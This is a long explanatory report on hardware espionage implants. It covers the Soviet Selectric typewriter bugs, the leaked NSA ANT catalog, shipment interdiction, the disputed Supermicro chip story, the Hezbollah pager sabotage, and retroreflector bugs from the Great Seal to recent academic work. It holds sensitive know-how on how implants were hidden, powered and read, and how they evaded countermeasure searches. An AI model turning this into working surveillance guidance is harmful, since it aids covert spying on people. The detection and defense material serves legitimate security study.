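Comparing a suspect machine with a known-good one can reveal a bug that nobody has seen before, even if the bug is switched off. But the searcher needs a trustworthy machine of exactly the same model and must be able to explain every harmless difference. The method is also slow. The team had used 10,000 sheets of Polaroid film, and one analyst had been discouraging colleagues from taking so many X-rays because film was hard to get. Arneson said he was lucky, because after looking at so many images for so many hours, he could easily have missed the bug.

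Maneki says six of the 44 typewriters in the shipment had implants. NSA's other history gives the number as ten, but Maneki's figure is more convincing because she accounts for all sixteen bugged typewriters. After the first six, searchers found seven more in Moscow and three in Leningrad.

The KGB also seems to have targeted the most sensitive offices. In her figures, about one in seven of the typewriters from those offices had an implant, compared with about one in thirty of the typewriters left behind in the embassy.

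### From moving metal to radio bursts

Most typewriters of the time had a separate metal arm for each character. A Selectric had a single ball with all the characters on its surface. When a typist pressed a key, the ball turned and tilted until the right character faced the paper.

Crypto Museum's *IBM Selectric Bug* explains that each key shifted its own combination of six small metal arms, which set the ball's tilt and rotation. Each arm either moved or stayed still, so the typewriter already encoded every character as a six-digit binary code that the Soviets only had to read.

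They replaced the six arms with copies made of non-magnetic metal, each with a strong magnet in its tip. They also replaced the support bar next to the arms with a hollow one that held the implant. When an arm moved, a sensor in the bar detected the change in the magnetic field. The implant converted the six readings into a digital signal, compressed it to four bits and stored it. Each time its memory filled, after eight characters, it sent them to a listening post in one short burst, using part of the typewriter's mechanism as an antenna.

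The compression made the text ambiguous. Six bits can represent 64 patterns, but four bits can represent only 16, which is fewer than the letters of the alphabet, so some characters had to share a code. Crypto Museum guesses that the nine most common letters each had their own code and the others shared codes in small groups. NSA analysts worked out how the Soviets could probably have recovered the text from the likelihood of different letters. If a code after T could mean either U or C, for example, U would be the better guess.

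The implant also didn't register the space bar, the backspace key or the hyphen, because none of them moved the ball. The Soviets therefore received a string of letters without spaces, which is tedious but not very difficult to read.

The NSA identified five generations of the implant. Three ran on eight to ten batteries, and two drew power from the wall socket. Four of the bugged machines arrived in Moscow in 1976 and 1977, five in February 1982 and four in January 1984. The operation lasted about eight years, but most of the Moscow typewriters the NSA found had been there for less than two and a half years.

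If the ally was France, the KGB delivered the last four a year after the French found its bugs in their teleprinters. The KGB may have assumed the French would not tell the Americans, or it may have thought the information was worth the risk.

### Why routine searches missed it

Security teams searched the embassy for hidden devices, work known as technical surveillance countermeasures (TSCM), but much of their equipment dated from the 1950s. Their spectrum analyzers, which display radio signals, were too slow to register the implants' short bursts. The Soviets had also chosen frequencies close to those of their own television stations, whose much stronger signals hid the bursts. They could also switch the implants off by remote control while a team was in the building. A newer analyzer might have caught a burst, but only if someone was typing, the implant was on and the analyzer was tuned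 to the right frequencies.

The teams also had nonlinear detectors, which can find electronics that are switched off. These detectors send out a radio signal and look for harmonics, which are multiples of the signal's frequency that electronic parts send back. The implant filtered out the harmonics. Maneki concludes that the Soviets knew how the Americans searched.

The Americans came close to finding the implants in 1978, when a technician examined the embassy's typewriters. He assumed that a bug would need power from the wall socket, so he X-rayed only the motor, the power switch and the capacitor that started the motor. Maneki says he found nothing because the implants still ran on batteries. But by her own dates, a typewriter with a wall-powered implant had arrived in November 1977. He may not have examined that typewriter, or its switch may have looked normal, since only some of the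 wall-powered implants came with a modified switch.

Six years later, an altered power switch caught Arneson's attention. Wall power meant the Soviets no longer had to worry about batteries running down, but it gave a searcher one more part to notice.

Also in 1978, inspectors found an antenna in an embassy chimney and never worked out what it was for. It was sized for 60 and 90 MHz, according to NSA's other history, and the implants used bands around 30, 60 and 90 MHz. Another clue was that the Soviets banned their own staff from typing classified documents on electric typewriters and sent manual ones to their embassies in diplomatic pouches. The State Department still did nothing to protect its typewriters.

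### How the KGB reached the machines

Nobody has established where the KGB installed the implants. Maneki thinks it was most likely while Soviet customs held the typewriters. NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician could do the job in half an hour. NSA's other history says it happened in transit, perhaps in Poland or Moscow. Equipment for classified work was supposed to travel with couriers, but a small part of it went by ordinary freight with the office furniture.

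The KGB could easily tell which of these typewriters were worth bugging, because some had TEMPEST modifications, which protect against eavesdropping by reducing compromising emanations.

Investigators found no indication that an American had helped. The design of the later battery-powered implants leaves some doubt about whether the KGB handled the typewriters again after delivery. These implants had a test point under a screw, where someone with a probe could check the batteries either before delivery or in the office.

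It is also unclear how the signals got from the typewriters to the listening post. The CBS Evening News' *Electronic Spy Operation* (1985), which made the case public, reported hidden antennas in the embassy walls. Crypto Museum considers this unlikely because the Americans inspected the building thoroughly. It suspects that the earliest implants were too weak to reach the listening post directly and relied on the antenna in the chimney.

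### How much the Soviets read

According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *1984* (2024), the NSA concluded that every document typed on the sixteen machines was most likely compromised. Maneki calls the implants a "lucrative source" but says the damage was hard to quantify. Even if every document was compromised, nobody had a list of what people had typed. The FBI tried to find out when each typewriter had arrived, where it had stood and who had used it, but the State Department routinely destroyed its records every two years.

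NSA's other history nevertheless names some of the offices, including those of the embassy's second-in-command, the consul general in Leningrad and the human rights officer. It says the Soviets got some of their best information from the typewriter in the agricultural attaché's office, a place that seemed much less sensitive. Perhaps investigators knew where the typewriters were in 1984 but not where they had been before. It is harder to explain how anyone knew which typewriters had been most useful to the Soviets, and the text after that claim is blacked out.

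A State Department team wrote a damage report in July 1985. An earlier, formerly Top Secret version of Maneki's NSA study, *Learning from the Enemy*, cites the report in its notes, but censors removed part of the damage assessment before releasing it. "Every document" is best read as an upper limit, because the Soviets could miss text whenever an implant was switched off, a battery died or reception was poor.

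### Capture before encryption

The NSA found no implants in the embassy's cipher machines, but those machines protected messages only in transit. If a secretary had typed the draft of a telegram on a bugged Selectric, the KGB could read it no matter how strong the cipher was.

Like the people who protected the embassy, the searchers focused too much on cipher equipment. Many expected to find the bug there, and they left the typewriters until late. An embassy normally kept its cipher machines in a shielded room guarded by Marines, but some of the typewriters used for the same secrets had arrived with the desks and chairs. Crypto Museum calls the implant one of the world's first keystroke loggers. Modern ones are programs or small devices that record what someone types on a computer, and they also capture text before it is encrypted.

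In 1988 the State Department opened a facility to inspect and package all equipment it sent abroad for handling unencrypted text. The NSA expanded its work on seals and packaging that reveal tampering, but these work only if people use them properly. In the spring of 1984, before Arneson's discovery, an NSA chemist visited a Navy ship and asked the man in charge of its cipher keys how he stored them. He had taken them all out of their tamper-proof canister, and he said the plastic bags the canister came in were excellent for storing fish bait.

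Diplomats in Moscow stopped trusting their typewriters. Jack Matlock, the ambassador in the late 1980s, wrote his drafts in longhand. After a later spy scandal, the embassy confiscated its electric typewriters and shut down its secure electronic communications. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2007), staff wrote classified telegrams in ballpoint on yellow legal pads, and a courier flew them to Frankfurt.

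## The leaked NSA catalog: hardware implants and intercepted shipments

On December 29, 2013, the German magazine Der Spiegel revealed an internal NSA catalog of about 50 pages. *Shopping for Spy Gear* (Appelbaum, Horchert and Stöcker, 2014) compares it to a mail-order catalog from which NSA staff could order tools for getting into computers, phones and networks. Prices ran from nothing to $250,000, the cost of a portable station that imitates a mobile phone mast. The public has never seen one of these American implants, whereas investigators learned about the Moscow typewriters thirty years earlier by taking them apart.

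The tools came from a division called ANT, which probably stands for Advanced or Access Network Technology. Its main customer was Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the NSA's hacking unit, which turned to ANT when its usual methods weren't enough.

Nobody has publicly identified the leaker. Crypto Museum's *NSA* reports a common belief that it was not Edward Snowden, which would mean the agency had at least one other leaker. The journalist James Bamford made this argument in 2016 after searching Snowden's files and failing to find some of the NSA documents that had become public.

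The pages of the catalog, NSA's *ANT Product Data* (2013), are dated from June 2008 to April 2009. Crypto Museum's *FIREWALK* dates them to January 2007, but that is the date of the manual the NSA used to classify them, which is printed at the foot of the pages. By the time of the leak, some of the servers the tools worked on were no longer for sale. The catalog therefore shows what a rich intelligence service could do in 2008, and such a service's current tools are presumably better.

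Der Spiegel found no sign that the manufacturers had helped the NSA or known about the tools. Cisco, whose firewalls are in the catalog, said it did not work with any government to put back doors in its products. Western Digital, Juniper and Huawei said they knew of no such modifications.

### A plug, a socket and a server

A hardware implant of this kind needs a small computer, a way to communicate and a hiding place. ANT built several of its implants from the same parts. TRINITY was a tiny computer in a single package, with a 180 MHz processor and 96 MB of memory. HOWLERMONKEY was a short- to medium-range radio that came in several shapes to fit different hiding places.

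COTTONMOUTH-I put both of these inside an ordinary-looking USB plug, at the end of a cable or permanently attached to a keyboard. It could load malicious software onto the computer and then exchange data with that software over the USB connection. The data left by radio, which made the plug useful against air-gapped machines, but somebody first had to get it into the room and plug it in.

In *COTTONMOUTH-I*, Schneier (2014) asked his readers how to detect such a plug. One reader thought that Windows would show an unfamiliar network device, and that a company could block its USB ports. Another had experimented with a small programmable device that imitated a keyboard, and Windows accepted it without showing the user anything. The second reader's argument is stronger, because few offices can block keyboards.

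The other two COTTONMOUTH models went inside the computer, in the block of sockets where users plug in their cables. Nothing stuck out, but someone had to open the machine to install them. COTTONMOUTH-II had no radio in the socket itself and relied on a separate long-range relay hidden elsewhere in the case.

FIREWALK also replaced a block of sockets, but it tapped the network cable. It could copy the traffic passing through, pick out what the NSA wanted and send it by radio. It could also insert its own traffic, which gave the agency's hackers a private tunnel into the network. The radio link bypassed the firewall, which inspects traffic between the network and the internet. If the nearest listening post was too far away, other implants in the building could relay the signal.

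DEITYBOUNCE altered the firmware of certain Dell servers and needed no extra hardware. When the server started up, the altered firmware ran before Windows had finished loading and reinstalled other spying software. The NSA could install DEITYBOUNCE remotely or by intercepting the server during shipping, and the second method didn't require a technical expert. The catalog page doesn't describe how stolen data left the server, because the software DEITYBOUNCE installed handled that. If the server was connected to the internet, the obvious route was that connection.

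IRONCHEF did a similar job on an HP server, using a hidden radio. If someone removed the spying software, operators at a listening post could contact the server by radio, find out why the software was gone, and reinstall it.

GODSURGE, a related tool, was a physical device that plugged into a motherboard connector used for testing and debugging, according to the security company LevelBlue. Someone who opens the case and knows what the board should look like has a fair chance of spotting it. Finding DEITYBOUNCE would instead require comparing the server's firmware with a clean copy.

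Press accounts often mix up the prices. The Register (2013) wrote that $200,000 would buy 50 COTTONMOUTH cables, but that is the price of COTTONMOUTH-II, which is not a cable. Mehnert, in *COTTONMOUTH I*, a page on the repair site iFixit, gives $20,000 for 50 cables, which is roughly the price of one. The catalog's own figures are these:

| Implant | Where it sits | Listed price | Price each | Status in the catalog |
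|---|---|---|---|---|
| COTTONMOUTH-I | USB plug | $1,015,000 for 50 | $20,300 | Available January 2009 |
| COTTONMOUTH-II | USB sockets, with a separate relay | $200,000 for 50 | $4,000 | Available September 2008, but not yet ready to deploy |
| COTTONMOUTH-III | Network and USB sockets | $1,248,000 for 50 | $24,960 | Available May 2009 |
| FIREWALK | Network and USB sockets | $537,000 for 50 | $10,740 | Prototype available August 2008 |
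| DEITYBOUNCE | Dell server firmware | $0 | $0 | Deployed |
| IRONCHEF | HP server firmware, with a hidden radio | $0 | $0 | Ready for delivery |

The catalog shows that the NSA had already used DEITYBOUNCE and had "widely deployed" JETPLOW, a similar tool for Cisco firewalls. It doesn't show that anyone ever used FIREWALK or the COTTONMOUTH devices in an operation. The catalog also includes cheap bugs of a different kind, such as the $30 RAGEMASTER, which an operator reads with a radar beam.

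### What the price leaves out

A price of $0 presumably means that the NSA's own staff could get another copy of finished software for free, since the tool must have cost something to develop. IRONCHEF also needs a hardware implant, so its price of $0 must leave out the hardware. The price of COTTONMOUTH-II looks incomplete too. It is described as containing the same digital hardware as COTTONMOUTH-I, which includes TRINITY, but TRINITY alone cost $6,250 each when bought by the hundred.

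Even a complete price would cover only the device. Someone also had to find out exactly which equipment the target used, because many of these tools worked on very few models. DEITYBOUNCE supported four models of Dell server and six versions of their firmware. Each time a Juniper firewall started, a tool called FEEDTROUGH checked the version of its operating system against a list. If the version wasn't on the list, the firewall started normally, without the NSA's software. A routine update could therefore cut off the agency's access until its engineers added support for the new version.

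Someone then has to install the device, and a radio implant also needs a receiver within range, which may mean renting a room nearby or hiding a relay. Hackers and analysts have to work through the data that comes back, possibly for years. TAREX, the NSA's program of field operatives, did part of the fieldwork. The Intercept found "hardware implant-enabling" among its listed tasks, and cites a former Defense Intelligence Agency officer who said TAREX units in Afghanistan usually had two or three people. Salaries and travel for even a small team would soon exceed the price of a plug.

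When a target finds one implant, others are also at risk, because the target and anyone it tells then know what to look for in other machines. The NSA tried to limit the political damage of discovery by using ordinary commercial parts, so that a device would not be traced to the agency. This probably helps with denials, but it doesn't protect other implants of the same design.

Cables with hidden implants have become far cheaper. RAND cites a commercial one that sells for $180, less than a hundredth of the price of COTTONMOUTH-I. Mehnert says the NSA's plug inspired one such product, the O.MG Cable, sold by the security-equipment company Hak5. A commercial cable may not match the NSA's radio or its ability to work with other implants. But even an attacker at the bottom of RAND's scale, with a budget of $1,000, could buy five, so an office can no longer assume that a rigged cable is the work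 of a state.

The cost of placing a cable on the right desk has not fallen as much as the cost of the hardware. For a state, placement was always the larger expense, so cheaper hardware helps the best-equipped spies less than it helps everyone else.

### Opening the box on the way

Interdiction removes the need to enter the building, because the target's own staff carry the implant inside and plug it in. The best account is *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an internal NSA newsletter article by the head of a TAO department. It describes how the agency took servers, routers and other network equipment to a secret location, where TAO staff installed "beacon" implants that later contact the NSA to signal that they are running.

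Two photographs accompany the article. One shows people carefully opening a package, and the other shows a "load station," the workbench where they install a beacon. The people's identities have been removed or obscured, but the name on the box is easy to read. Techdirt's *Cisco Goes Straight To The President To Complain About The NSA* points out the Cisco logo.

The journalist Glenn Greenwald published the article and photographs in a book in May 2014. In a passage quoted in Dark Reading's *NSA Reportedly Adds Backdoors To US-Made Routers*, he says that the NSA "routinely" received or intercepted equipment leaving the United States and resealed the packages with a factory seal. The newsletter article doesn't give the number of operations. It calls them some of TAO's "most productive" because they put access points in networks that were otherwise hard to enter, which could describe a few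 very good operations or hundreds of ordinary ones.

Der Spiegel released a fuller copy of the NSA article in January 2015, which revealed that one operation had targeted the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment. The NSA had altered equipment on its way there for use in the country's internet backbone. This was the implant that called back only after several months. The analysts then discovered that Syria's mobile phone network used the same backbone, so the implant gave them access to that network, which they had never broken into.

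The delay shows a weakness of the method. The NSA could choose which box to open, but not when or exactly where the customer would install the equipment. The Syrians happened to put theirs in a better place than the agency had expected, but another customer might have left it in a storeroom.

The photographs caused more trouble for Cisco than for the NSA. Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, complained to President Obama, and the company later began shipping some equipment to addresses unconnected with the customer, as Schneier noted on his blog. This defense makes sense because an interceptor has to know which of thousands of similar boxes to open. It seems less likely to work for a large data center, which receives truckloads of equipment at a well-known address. It also fails if the interceptor can read the seller's order records.

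Geography helped the NSA intercept shipments, because many of the world's routers came from American companies and some passed through American territory on their way to foreign buyers. The KGB probably had a similar advantage when the embassy's typewriters went through Soviet customs. China has a different advantage because its factories make much of the world's computer hardware, and an intelligence service with access to a factory doesn't need to intercept shipments.

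### The Supermicro dispute

Bloomberg Businessweek's disputed story of October 2018 said that operatives of the People's Liberation Army had arranged for factories in China to add tiny chips to Supermicro's motherboards. According to Bloomberg, the attack reached almost 30 American companies, including Apple, Amazon and suppliers to the government. The story said that 17 unnamed people had confirmed that someone had manipulated the hardware or had described other parts of the attack.

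The idea is technically sound. A server contains a second, smaller computer called the baseboard management controller, which lets administrators restart and repair the machine remotely. Whoever controls it has great power over the server. In Bloomberg's illustration, the spy chip sat where the board had room for an optional memory chip, next to the wires that carry the controller's software. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack* calculates that a chip with six connections could use four to tap the signal wires there and two to draw power. Such a chip could make limited changes to the software as it passed, though it would need completely custom packaging.

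But *Do I Have a Hardware Implant?*, a guide for worried server owners, notes that the chip in the illustration and its position were only representative, and that nobody had published any technical signs that an owner could use to recognize the attack. The analysis therefore shows that such an attack could work, which few experts had doubted, but not whether one took place.

The denials were unusually specific, and *Modchips of the State* collects several of them. Amazon's head of security, Steve Schmidt, said the company had never found modified hardware or malicious chips in Supermicro motherboards, and had never taken part in a government investigation of them. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, said "This did not happen." The US director of national intelligence had seen no evidence of the attack, and an NSA official worried that security experts were "chasing shadows." In December 2018,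 Supermicro said an outside firm had tested current and older boards and found nothing.

Companies and intelligence agencies sometimes have reasons to hide a breach, but these statements are so direct that they could hardly mislead without being false. It is easier to believe that the story was false and several anonymous sources misunderstood a real but different incident than that executives of two of the world's largest companies lied in plain words, at considerable legal risk.

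In *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, Schneier (2018) found the attack plausible but did not think it was real. He argued that if someone had put malicious chips on motherboards in large numbers, a photograph of one would already have appeared. He also thought there were easier and less obvious ways to put a back door in such equipment. Later evidence supports the second point. In 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described iLOBleed, a malicious program that infected the management controllers of HP servers. It gave an attacker much of what the alleged chip would have, without an added chip.

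The lack of a specimen of Bloomberg's chip is weaker evidence than it first seems, because nobody has produced one of the NSA's catalog implants either. LevelBlue recommends some healthy skepticism for that reason in its undated post on how to find the NSA's implants. But those implants are described in documents, while the only evidence for Bloomberg's chip is anonymous testimony. The NSA also sold its plugs in packs of 50 for use against chosen targets, some of which would have kept quiet about a discovery. Chips in the servers of almost 30 companies would have passed through many more hands, and many people went looking for them after October 2018.

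A year later, no other reporting had confirmed the story's central claim, according to a Wired article quoted in Slashdot's *Invisible Hardware Hacks Allowing Full Remote Access Cost Pennies*. By then, the hacker conference Defcon had given the story mock awards for "most overhyped bug" and "most epic fail." Such implants may still be a danger even if the story was wrong, since the Wired article was about how cheaply someone could build one.

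Bloomberg returned to the subject in February 2021 with *The Long Hack*, which reported three discoveries. In 2010 the Department of Defense found thousands of servers sending data to China because of code hidden in their startup chips. In 2014 Intel traced a breach to a server that had downloaded malware from a supplier's update site. In 2015 the FBI warned several companies about an extra chip in one manufacturer's servers. The article also cited Supermicro's May 2019 statement to investors that intruders had broken into its networks over several years.

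Only the third discovery resembles the original story. The other two, altered startup code and a malicious update, are attacks on software that an intruder in a supplier's network might carry out without going near a factory. The follow-up makes it more believable that Chinese hackers used Supermicro to reach its customers. It adds little evidence that the chip existed, because it again relied on what people said they had seen or heard and produced no chip.

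On the public evidence, the 2018 story was probably wrong, at least about the scale of the operation, but that shouldn't reassure buyers much. In *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems*, Schneier calls supply-chain security an "insurmountable problem" because people from dozens of countries are involved in making every computer, and any of those governments could pressure its own citizens. He thinks making everything in the United States is unrealistic and would rather see research into systems that stay secure even when some of their parts are compromised.

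### When the spies are the supplier

An intelligence service can also run or recruit the company that makes the product. The 2004 briefing paper that mentions undercover NSA staff, published by The Intercept, also says the agency worked with foreign companies to make their products "exploitable," but it does not name the companies or the products.

The clearest public case is an Israeli operation against Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. On September 17, 2024, thousands of pagers that Hezbollah had given its members exploded across Lebanon and in Syria. Many of the group's walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The two attacks killed dozens of people, including children, and injured thousands. The pagers carried the brand of a Taiwanese company, Gold Apollo, which said a firm in Budapest had made them under license. The New York Times reported that the firm was an Israeli front and that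 Israeli intelligence had built the pagers with explosives in their batteries. In November, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu acknowledged approving the operation.

The pager operation proves that a state can take over the supply of an electronic product, deliver thousands of altered devices to a wary buyer and keep the secret for months. But it was sabotage rather than spying, and a pager is much simpler than a server. Hezbollah was also unusually easy to deceive because it couldn't buy openly from well-known manufacturers. The case is not evidence that China altered Supermicro's boards.

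It also defeats comparison with a clean machine, the method that exposed the typewriter bugs. If every pager in a shipment contains the same hidden explosive, comparing them with each other won't reveal it, and a buyer who has dealt only with the front company has no clean pager to compare them with.

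## Retroreflectors: bugs powered and read by a radio beam

The typewriter bugs and the NSA's radio implants had transmitters, which need power and can give a bug away. A retroreflector has no transmitter and gives off nothing unless a spy outside aims a radio beam at it. It then changes the beam's reflection in step with the sound or data the spy wants.

### The carved seal in Moscow

In 1945 Soviet schoolchildren gave the American ambassador in Moscow, Averell Harriman, a carved wooden Great Seal of the United States. It hung in the ambassador's residence for seven years with a bug inside. In *The Great Seal Bug*, Reuvers and Simons (2015) reconstruct how the device worked. They have since checked their account against the FBI's laboratory report, which the bureau declassified in 2019.

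The bug was a copper cylinder less than an inch across, with a nine-inch antenna and no battery to run down. A very thin metal membrane closed one end, with a flat disc just behind it. A hollow metal chamber like this responds strongly to one radio frequency, much as a bottle sounds one note when someone blows across it. Speech reached the membrane through tiny holes under the eagle's beak and made it vibrate. The vibration changed the gap between the membrane and the disc, which changed the chamber's resonant frequency. The beam's frequency stayed the same, so the chamber moved in and out of tune with it, and the reflection grew stronger and weaker with the speaker's voice.

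NSA's *Cold War* (2021), a museum account, says the beam came from a parked van. Reuvers and Simons think a nearby building is more realistic, because somebody would have noticed the van over seven years.

The Soviets' radio beam led to the bug's discovery. In 1951 a British radio operator listening to Soviet military aircraft heard the voice of the British air attaché. An engineer searched the British embassy and noticed strong radio signals, but found no microphone. An American later overheard a conversation from the American ambassador's residence, but the first American search found nothing either.

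Joseph Bezjian of the State Department suspected that the Soviets had known about that search in advance. In September 1952 he had his equipment sent ahead and came to the residence as a house guest. While the new ambassador, George Kennan, dictated a harmless text, Bezjian searched with a receiver that picked up a wide range of frequencies at once. He traced the signal to the wall behind the seal, and it disappeared when he took the seal down. He slept with the bug under his pillow that night so nobody could steal it.

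It is difficult to determine how much the Soviets learned, according to the CIA's *Compromise of the Great Seal*. They probably heard more than the ambassador's business, because Secretary of State George Marshall used the same room as a temporary office during a conference of foreign ministers in 1947.

The FBI had two working replicas within three months, but making a bug dependable enough for an operation was harder. A Dutch laboratory working with the CIA on a version to use against the Soviet ambassador in The Hague didn't get a cavity microphone to work reliably until 1965.

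### Why the reflection carries the data

Newer retroreflectors use a transistor or a pair of diodes in place of the membrane. Any piece of metal reflects some of the radio energy that hits it, and the amount depends on what is connected to the metal. Granier, Davy and colleagues (2026), in *Reflecthernet*, give the standard formula for an antenna with something attached to it, which engineers call the load:

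Γ = (Z_load − Z_ant*) / (Z_load + Z_ant)

Γ is the share of the incoming wave's amplitude that comes back. Z is impedance, the opposition to alternating current, and the star marks a complex conjugate, a mathematical adjustment for timing. Γ is 0 when the load matches the antenna, so nothing comes back, and 1 when the load is an open circuit, so the whole wave comes back.

In a bugged cable, the metal shielding serves as the antenna and the transistor as the load. The data wire switches the transistor on and off, so the cable reflects the radio beam differently for a 1 than for a 0. The implant needs no software on the computer and stores no data.

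A real implant never gets close to 0 or 1. The difference between its two states is a small change in a much larger echo from walls, furniture and other objects. The receiver also picks up the beam directly from the transmitter beside it, usually on the same frequency as the implant's reply. If this direct signal is too strong, the receiver can't detect the reply. The FBI report shows that the Great Seal bug replied at the beam's frequency. Some writers had thought it replied at three times that frequency, which would have avoided the problem.

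Distance is the other difficulty. The beam spreads out on its way to the implant and the reflection spreads out on its way back, so the returning signal weakens with the fourth power of the distance. Doubling the range takes sixteen times the power. Granier and colleagues read their implant from 3 meters with about 20 milliwatts. By the same rule, 30 meters would take 200 watts, and more through a wall. More power also makes it harder to keep the transmitted beam from overwhelming the receiver, though better antennas can help with both problems.

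### The NSA's versions

The NSA catalog of 2008 and 2009 lists a family of these bugs called ANGRYNEIGHBOR. One of them, RAGEMASTER, fits inside the thick lump near the end of a VGA cable, the standard analog connection between a computer and its monitor at the time. It taps only the red wire, which gave the clearest picture in tests, according to the catalog page reprinted in Schneier on Security's *RAGEMASTER* (2014). Equipment at the listening post works out where each line of the picture begins and rebuilds the screen image. The page lists the device as operational.

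SURLYSPAWN does the same for keystrokes from a wired keyboard. According to the page in Schneier on Security's *SURLYSPAWN*, someone has to touch the target only once, to install the implant. The NSA planned to extend it to laptop keyboards.

LOUDAUTO, a room microphone, is a less pure example because it runs on a battery. It uses so little power that the battery would lose charge faster on its own, according to Schneier on Security's *LOUDAUTO* (2014). According to the catalog, it can pick up ordinary office speech when the person talking is more than 20 feet from the bug. The page's description of its abilities doesn't state how far the radar can be from the bug.

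The catalog does give a distance for TAWDRYYARD, a beacon that helps operators find planted RAGEMASTER units. Operators could locate the beacon "quite easily" within 50 feet of the radar, according to Schneier on Security's *TAWDRYYARD* (2014). Reading a whole screen from that distance would be harder, because a beacon only has to be detected. A listening post therefore seems more likely to be in the next room or across a narrow street than several blocks away.

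The beam came from a portable radar unit called the CTX4000. It put out up to 2 watts, or up to a kilowatt with external amplifiers, according to Schneier on Security's *CTX4000* (2014). The NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were developing a replacement called PHOTOANGLO, which was to weigh under 10 pounds and fit in a slim briefcase. Its planned bandwidth, the range of frequencies it could handle at once, was 450 MHz, ten times that of the CTX4000, according to Schneier on Security's *PHOTOANGLO* (2014). Bandwidth limits how fast a signal the radar can read.

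### Rebuilding the bugs

Outsiders soon showed that the idea works. In 2014 radio engineer Michael Ossmann rebuilt several of the bugs for the NSA Playset, a project to recreate the catalog's tools. After much trial and error, he found that a bug could be little more than a tiny transistor and a 2-centimeter wire, according to a report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Building Retro Reflectors* (2014). Hackaday's *Homebrew NSA Bugs* (2014) describes a version of LOUDAUTO that a hobbyist known as GBPPR2 built the same year.

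Neither project established the method's range or speed. Wakabayashi, Maruyama and colleagues measured both in *A Feasibility Study of Radio-frequency Retroreflector Attack* (2018), using about $5,000 of equipment. They put a transistor in a straight cable and fed it a simple test pattern at 2 megabits a second. At 10 meters they read 29 of 31 bits correctly, and at 11 meters they could decode nothing. From 1 meter they could read 10 megabits a second but not 20, probably because of their receiver's limits.

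Reading keystrokes from a real keyboard was much harder. The team typed on a USB keyboard with a bugged cable and recovered 96 of 97 characters from 1.5 meters, but none from 2 meters. The best distance in a clean test is therefore a poor guide to the range in an office. Wakabayashi and colleagues attribute part of the gap to their own decoding software, so a more careful attacker would probably do better.

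*Electromagnetic Information Extortion from Electronic Devices Using Interceptor and Its Countermeasure* (Kinugawa, Fujimoto and Hayashi, 2019) reported a longer range of 5 meters. The researchers used up to 10 watts and arranged the antennas so that less of the beam went straight into the receiver. They read a keyboard's signals and the words on a VGA screen, picked up test tones through a smart speaker's microphone, and recovered an encryption device's secret key. Without the implants, the same receiver picked up nothing useful from any of the devices.

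Some of these tests were easy. The typist typed only the letter A, and the encryption device was slow and used a key that was one short pattern repeated sixteen times. But the experiment covers a wider range of targets than the catalog does, and the parts for an implant cost only a few dollars.

### From analog video to digital links

RAGEMASTER was well suited to its target, an analog video cable. The voltage in such a cable sets the brightness of the picture, so a weak or noisy copy of the signal still produces a blurred picture. A digital link sends coded bits, usually much faster, and a few errors can ruin a whole block of data.

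The CTX4000 was too slow for some screens of its day, according to a post on Yarchive. Kinugawa and colleagues give 65 MHz as the bandwidth needed to separate every pixel of a 1024 by 768 VGA screen, and the CTX4000 had 45 MHz. HDMI, a common digital replacement for VGA, sends about 1.5 billion bits a second on each of three pairs of wires for ordinary full-HD video. That rate looks too high even for PHOTOANGLO as planned in 2008.

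One of Schneier's readers found it interesting that the catalog had no such bug for digital video. Another replied that many offices still had VGA in 2008, so the agency had little need for one yet. The agency has had eighteen years since then to develop one, but the earlier attacks that Granier and colleagues list include none on HDMI or DisplayPort, so any claim that spies can read those cables this way is a guess.

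Granier and colleagues targeted Ethernet, the usual wired office network. They bugged a 100-megabit cable, which carries 125 million symbols a second. The fastest digital link in the earlier attacks they list carried 2 million. In an ordinary office, with nothing between the antennas and the cable, they recorded the traffic from 3 meters away with fewer than one bit in ten wrong.

The researchers call this near-complete recovery, which seems generous, because a few wrong bits in a hundred damage many bytes. In their best example, from a shielded test chamber, they rebuilt a packet with about one bit in a hundred wrong and could read its addresses and contents. The implant covers only one direction of traffic, and the recording equipment's memory filled in about two milliseconds. A spy would need to record continuously, which the researchers consider feasible with more work.

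Most office links now run at a gigabit or more. One version of the implant can force a gigabit link down to 100 megabits, but software at either end can detect the change. The cable should be inspected if a link that should run at a gigabit is running at 100 megabits.

The implant copies whatever is on the wire, so encrypted traffic stays encrypted. But internal networks often carry some unencrypted traffic, especially if their owners think being cut off from the internet makes them safe.

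Granier and Sarrazin (2026), in *Radio-Frequency Retroreflector Attacks*, describe how to get a color picture by reading several implants in one VGA cable at once. They also focused a beam through 50 centimeters of material that scatters radio waves, and gained about 15 decibels (roughly thirty times the power) over a simple antenna. The object behind the material was a transmitter, not an implant, so the experiment doesn't yet show that an attacker could read a bug through a thick wall.

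The attack in *RadKey* (Wang, Qian and Zeng, 2026) doesn't use the cable. Its tag is about an inch across, has no battery and sticks to the underside of a desk. A sensor picks up the vibration and sound of typing and shifts the frequency of the signal the tag reflects. Vibration travels through the desk faster than sound travels through air, and the gap between their arrival times helps distinguish the keys. A language model predicts the intended text, and the system uses those predictions to read later keystrokes more accurately, so the spy doesn't need samples of the victim's typing.

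Wang and colleagues report that their prototype works through a wall. The keyboard has to be on the same desk as the tag, and the spy has to know the keyboard's model. But the speed and encoding of the digital link don't matter, because the tag responds to the keys themselves. In that respect, the tag is closer to the Great Seal bug than to anything in the NSA's cable family.

### Finding the beam or the bug

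While someone is reading a retroreflector, the beam is fairly easy to detect. It has made only one trip when it reaches the victim's room, so it is far stronger there than the reflection the spy has to catch. Jacob Appelbaum, who publicly presented the NSA catalog, said the CTX4000's known frequency band makes it detectable (Security Affairs' *How the NSA Monitors Target Computers with Radar Wave Devices*). Phones and navigation satellites use parts of the same band, so a monitor would have to pick out a strong, steady signal that doesn't belong there.

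Searchers can detect the beam only while it is on. A spy who learns of a search can switch it off until the searchers leave, as the Soviets probably did in 1951. A receiver that stays in the room and records all the time is therefore a better defense than occasional searches.

Searchers can also supply their own beam. Kinugawa and colleagues aimed one at a monitor with a bugged cable and saw a new signal that repeated sixty times a second, the screen's refresh rate. This works whether or not the spy is listening, but it takes time, because each implant responds best at frequencies that depend on the cable or circuit board around it. Ordinary factory tests for radio interference may miss an implant because they test separately for what a device emits and how it withstands outside signals.

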